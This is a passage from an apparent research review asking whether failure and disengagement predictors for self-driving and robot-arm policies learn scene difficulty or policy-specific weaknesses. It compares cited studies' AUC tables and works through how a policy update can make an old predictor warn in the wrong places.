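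This is good evidence for a substantial scene term, but it doesn't show how large the interaction is. The paper doesn't compare the score with one trained on the new planner's own failures, and a rough ranking of scenes would be enough to produce the trend. In about half of a random sample of the data, the Waymo car was the only road user moving, and almost any planner will avoid a collision there. The paper suggests that a simple rule for discarding such scenes might replace the model. The score also uses the whole recorded scene, including what the other road users did later, so it can't give advance warning.

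The same experiment contains something close to a software update. The team trained versions of the planner on different tenths of the data:

| Training scenes | Collisions | Left the route | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 1.34% | 0.67% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 1.14% | 0.98% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 1.33% | 0.74% |

The version trained on the hardest scenes had far fewer collisions than the random version in difficult test scenes, but did no better, and sometimes worse, in easy ones. Its rate of leaving the road no longer rose with the old difficulty score, so the score no longer predicted that kind of failure. Retraining had therefore changed where the planner failed as well as how often.

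Swapping one policy for another gives a cleaner comparison on robot arms, because researchers can run several policies on the same tasks. *Foresight* (2026) trained a failure detector on recordings of one policy and tested it on another. Three of the policies, π0.5, ACT and SmolVLA, controlled a real arm that arranged objects on a table.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 |
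| SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 |
| π0.5 | SmolVLA | 0.67 |
| ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 |

Evidently, a detector trained on π0.5 can work almost as well on ACT, while one trained on ACT can be close to useless on π0.5. *Foresight* attributes this to π0.5's broader range of behaviour, which includes recoveries from mistakes. A detector trained only on ACT may treat a recovery as a failure. If this also holds for cars, a predictor trained on an old policy could raise false alarms because the new policy has learned to correct itself. But these detectors judge whole attempts at a task, while a disengagement predictor has to judge the next few seconds.

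Liu and colleagues also moved their robot monitor between policies without retraining it, and they report that it still detected failures well enough to be useful. This was possible because the monitor uses only camera images and the proposed actions.

The data for a proper swap already exist for cars. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, ran three end-to-end driving models on the same 220 routes in the simulator CARLA. No human supervised these drives, so there is no driver term. For each driving model, they trained a small linear predictor on its internal representations of other road users, the road and the car's own plan. The predictors forecast collisions, traffic-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route up to two seconds ahead. The test routes were not in the training data.

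| Driving model | AUC on test routes | AUC on 220 further routes |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.923 |

The second column shows that the predictors work in new places with the same policy. A policy swap would test the reverse, a new policy in the same places. The team could not simply connect UniAD's predictor to VAD, because each predictor takes its own driving model's internal numbers as input. But anyone with the same recordings could train a predictor on camera images from DriveTransformer's drives and test it on UniAD's and VAD's. *Foresight* suggests doing this in both directions.

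Liang and colleagues tested which of DriveTransformer's internal representations mattered for predicting failures. Removing the representation of the car's own plan caused the largest loss among the three, lowering the AUC from 0.833 to 0.784 and the share of failures with a warning from 50 to 31 percent. A predictor that used only the road representation also reached an AUC of 0.784, so much of the signal may come from the road layout. However, DriveTransformer exchanges information between its parts, so its road representation may also contain some information about the plan.

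### Different failures in the same scenes

A predictor's success on a second driving policy depends on how similarly the two policies fail. If all policies had difficulty with the same scenes, the interaction between policy and scene would hardly matter.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested eight driving systems on sets of cases ordered by criticality. Some systems failed in cases that were not among the most critical, and the end-to-end systems did so much more often than the modular ones. Three of the eight, Autoware, MILE and Transfuser, failed to move in lane-change tests however critical the case was, so a difficulty score could not have predicted these failures.

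Learned planners may fail in easy scenes because they have learned shortcuts. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists several that earlier research found, such as copying the human driver's previous action or relying on the car's own current motion. A planner that has learned to continue whatever it was doing may stay stopped on an empty road.

The ranking of two policies can also reverse between sets of scenes. *Fail2Drive* (2026) compares driving models on familiar routes and on routes with unfamiliar changes, using a score that combines driving quality with the share of routes completed successfully. PlanT 2.0, which gets information directly from the simulator, scored 86.4 on familiar routes, the best of the learned models. On the changed routes its score fell by 25 percent to about 65, below the 67.5 of TransFuser++, which relies on a camera and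 lidar. Such a reversal is an interaction on any scale, so it can't be an artefact of using log-odds. But the scores are for whole groups of routes, so they don't measure how much the two models' failures differ from one junction to the next.

Retraining experiments support the same conclusion. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained two planners on scenes that had been artificially made dangerous. Retraining on scenes designed without a particular planner in mind lowered SparseDrive's collision rate to 19.1 percent but left DiffusionDrive's at 38.8 percent, no better than before. Retraining on scenes that targeted each planner's own failures improved both planners. The two kinds of scene also differed in the driving they presented as correct, so the targeting may not explain the whole difference.

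On the other hand, policies share many failures. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), two robot policies attempted the same 510 tasks, and both failed on 164. On the tasks that needed the most precision, both failed in 65 of 80 attempts. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the tasks. But the same AI agent directed both policies and did some of the lifting and transport itself, so it may have caused some of the shared failures. Only 58 of the 164 shared failures ended with the same type of decisive mistake with both policies. Knowing that a task is hard may be enough for a warning, but an engineer who wants to repair the policy needs to know which mistake it makes.

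Comparisons between policies also have to allow for how far each one drives. In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the distances planned by six driving policies varied by a factor of four. Collisions with pedestrians depended on that distance and hardly at all on whether the policy could see the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive planned only half the distance a human drove. Policies that planned such short distances almost never reached the pedestrian, so their low collision rates don't show that they handle pedestrians well. A predictor trained on a hesitant policy and applied to a faster one would probably underestimate the risk, even if the two policies had the same weaknesses.

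### What the disengagement predictors probably learned

Several results point to scene difficulty for BMW. Kuhn's image model predicted most failures seven seconds ahead, often before their cause could be visible, and low speed was a strong cue. Adding the car's motion to the image model also improved it almost as much as adding the planned trajectories did, so the predictor does not seem to have relied heavily on this particular policy's plans.

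The car's motion depends on the policy as well as the scene, though. For example, BMW's software may have slowed down where its uncertainty was high. Comparing its speed with that of human drivers on the same street would help to separate the policy's effect from the street's.

The revised plans before a disengagement are the best sign of policy weakness in the BMW data, because they show the software failing to settle on an action. Liang and colleagues tested a similar signal with a fixed formula that measures changes in recent plans and controls. It predicted failures with an AUC of 0.715 for DriveTransformer, 0.751 for UniAD and 0.810 for VAD. The formula worked for all three policies without training on their failures, which makes it attractive after a software update. The signal could still reflect scene difficulty, since a confusing junction might make any planner revise its plans.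 Nobody has checked whether two planners revise their plans in the same places.

Studies that use a policy's internal numbers also haven't settled whether predictors detect policy weakness or scene difficulty. Liang and colleagues' internal predictor beat both their plan-revision formula and a simple classifier trained on the same plan-revision features. Advani and colleagues saw no clear gain from internal numbers, either in VAD or in LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car. LaneSegNet's finished map predicted its errors with an AUC of 0.825, against 0.780 for its internal representations, and combining the two did not help. The two studies used different baselines and failure labels, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A predictor that reads a policy's internal numbers has not necessarily learned that policy's weaknesses, because those numbers also contain information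 about the scene.

The clearest known policy weakness is that Hecker and colleagues' network has no route. A network with a route would do better at junctions, so part of this error comes from the interaction between policy and scene. Someone who didn't know how the researchers built the network would see the failures on their map as ordinary scene difficulty.

Scene difficulty is therefore the simpler explanation for most of these predictors' performance, and the Waymo result makes it more plausible. The experiments with several policies show that policies also have real weaknesses that a predictor could learn. No one has run BMW's predictor on a second policy, so it is unknown how much of an AUC like BMW's comes from scene difficulty and how much from policy weakness.

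### When a difficulty warning stops working

One reply is that the distinction doesn't matter to the person in the car. A driver should pay attention at a difficult junction whether or not the difficulty is peculiar to this software. A scene-difficulty model also has an advantage when a policy is new and has no recorded failures yet. In that situation, Waymo used its score to gradually shift the new planner's training towards difficult scenes. This cut collisions by about 15 percent compared with training on all the data, while using only a tenth of the data.

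This reply holds as long as the policy keeps failing in the same places. Suppose a predictor trained on policy A sounds an alarm at every left turn and never at roadworks. The table shows 100 passes through each scene before and after each of two possible updates to the policy. One update halves the odds of a disengagement everywhere, and the other fixes only how the policy handles left turns.

| | Rate at left turns | Rate at roadworks | Disengagements with an alarm | Alarms followed by a disengagement | AUC |
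|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 5% | 80% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Halved everywhere | 11% | 2.6% | 81% | 11% | 0.67 |
| Left turns repaired | 2% | 5% | 29% | 2% | 0.39 |

After the general improvement, the predictor ranks scenes as well as before. Its probabilities are too high, but the developer can correct them with a single adjustment. After the repair to the policy, by contrast, the predictor warns in the wrong place. Changing the threshold won't fix this, so the predictor needs new examples of where the policy fails.

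Developers use disengagements to make repairs of this kind. *DTCCL* (2025), a method for improving the planners of automated buses, treats each disengagement as a valuable training example in which the human's action differed from the policy's. Training on those examples is meant to remove the difference. If it succeeds, the new policy no longer fails in the situations from which the predictor learned to recognize failures.

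A developer can notice the change by counting disengagements separately in the scenes where the old predictor gives an alarm. In the example, 20 left turns in a row without a disengagement would be strong evidence of the change, because a run like that would happen only about 1 percent of the time at the old rate of 20 percent. At an old rate of 0.2 percent, equally strong evidence would require about 2,200 such turns in a row.
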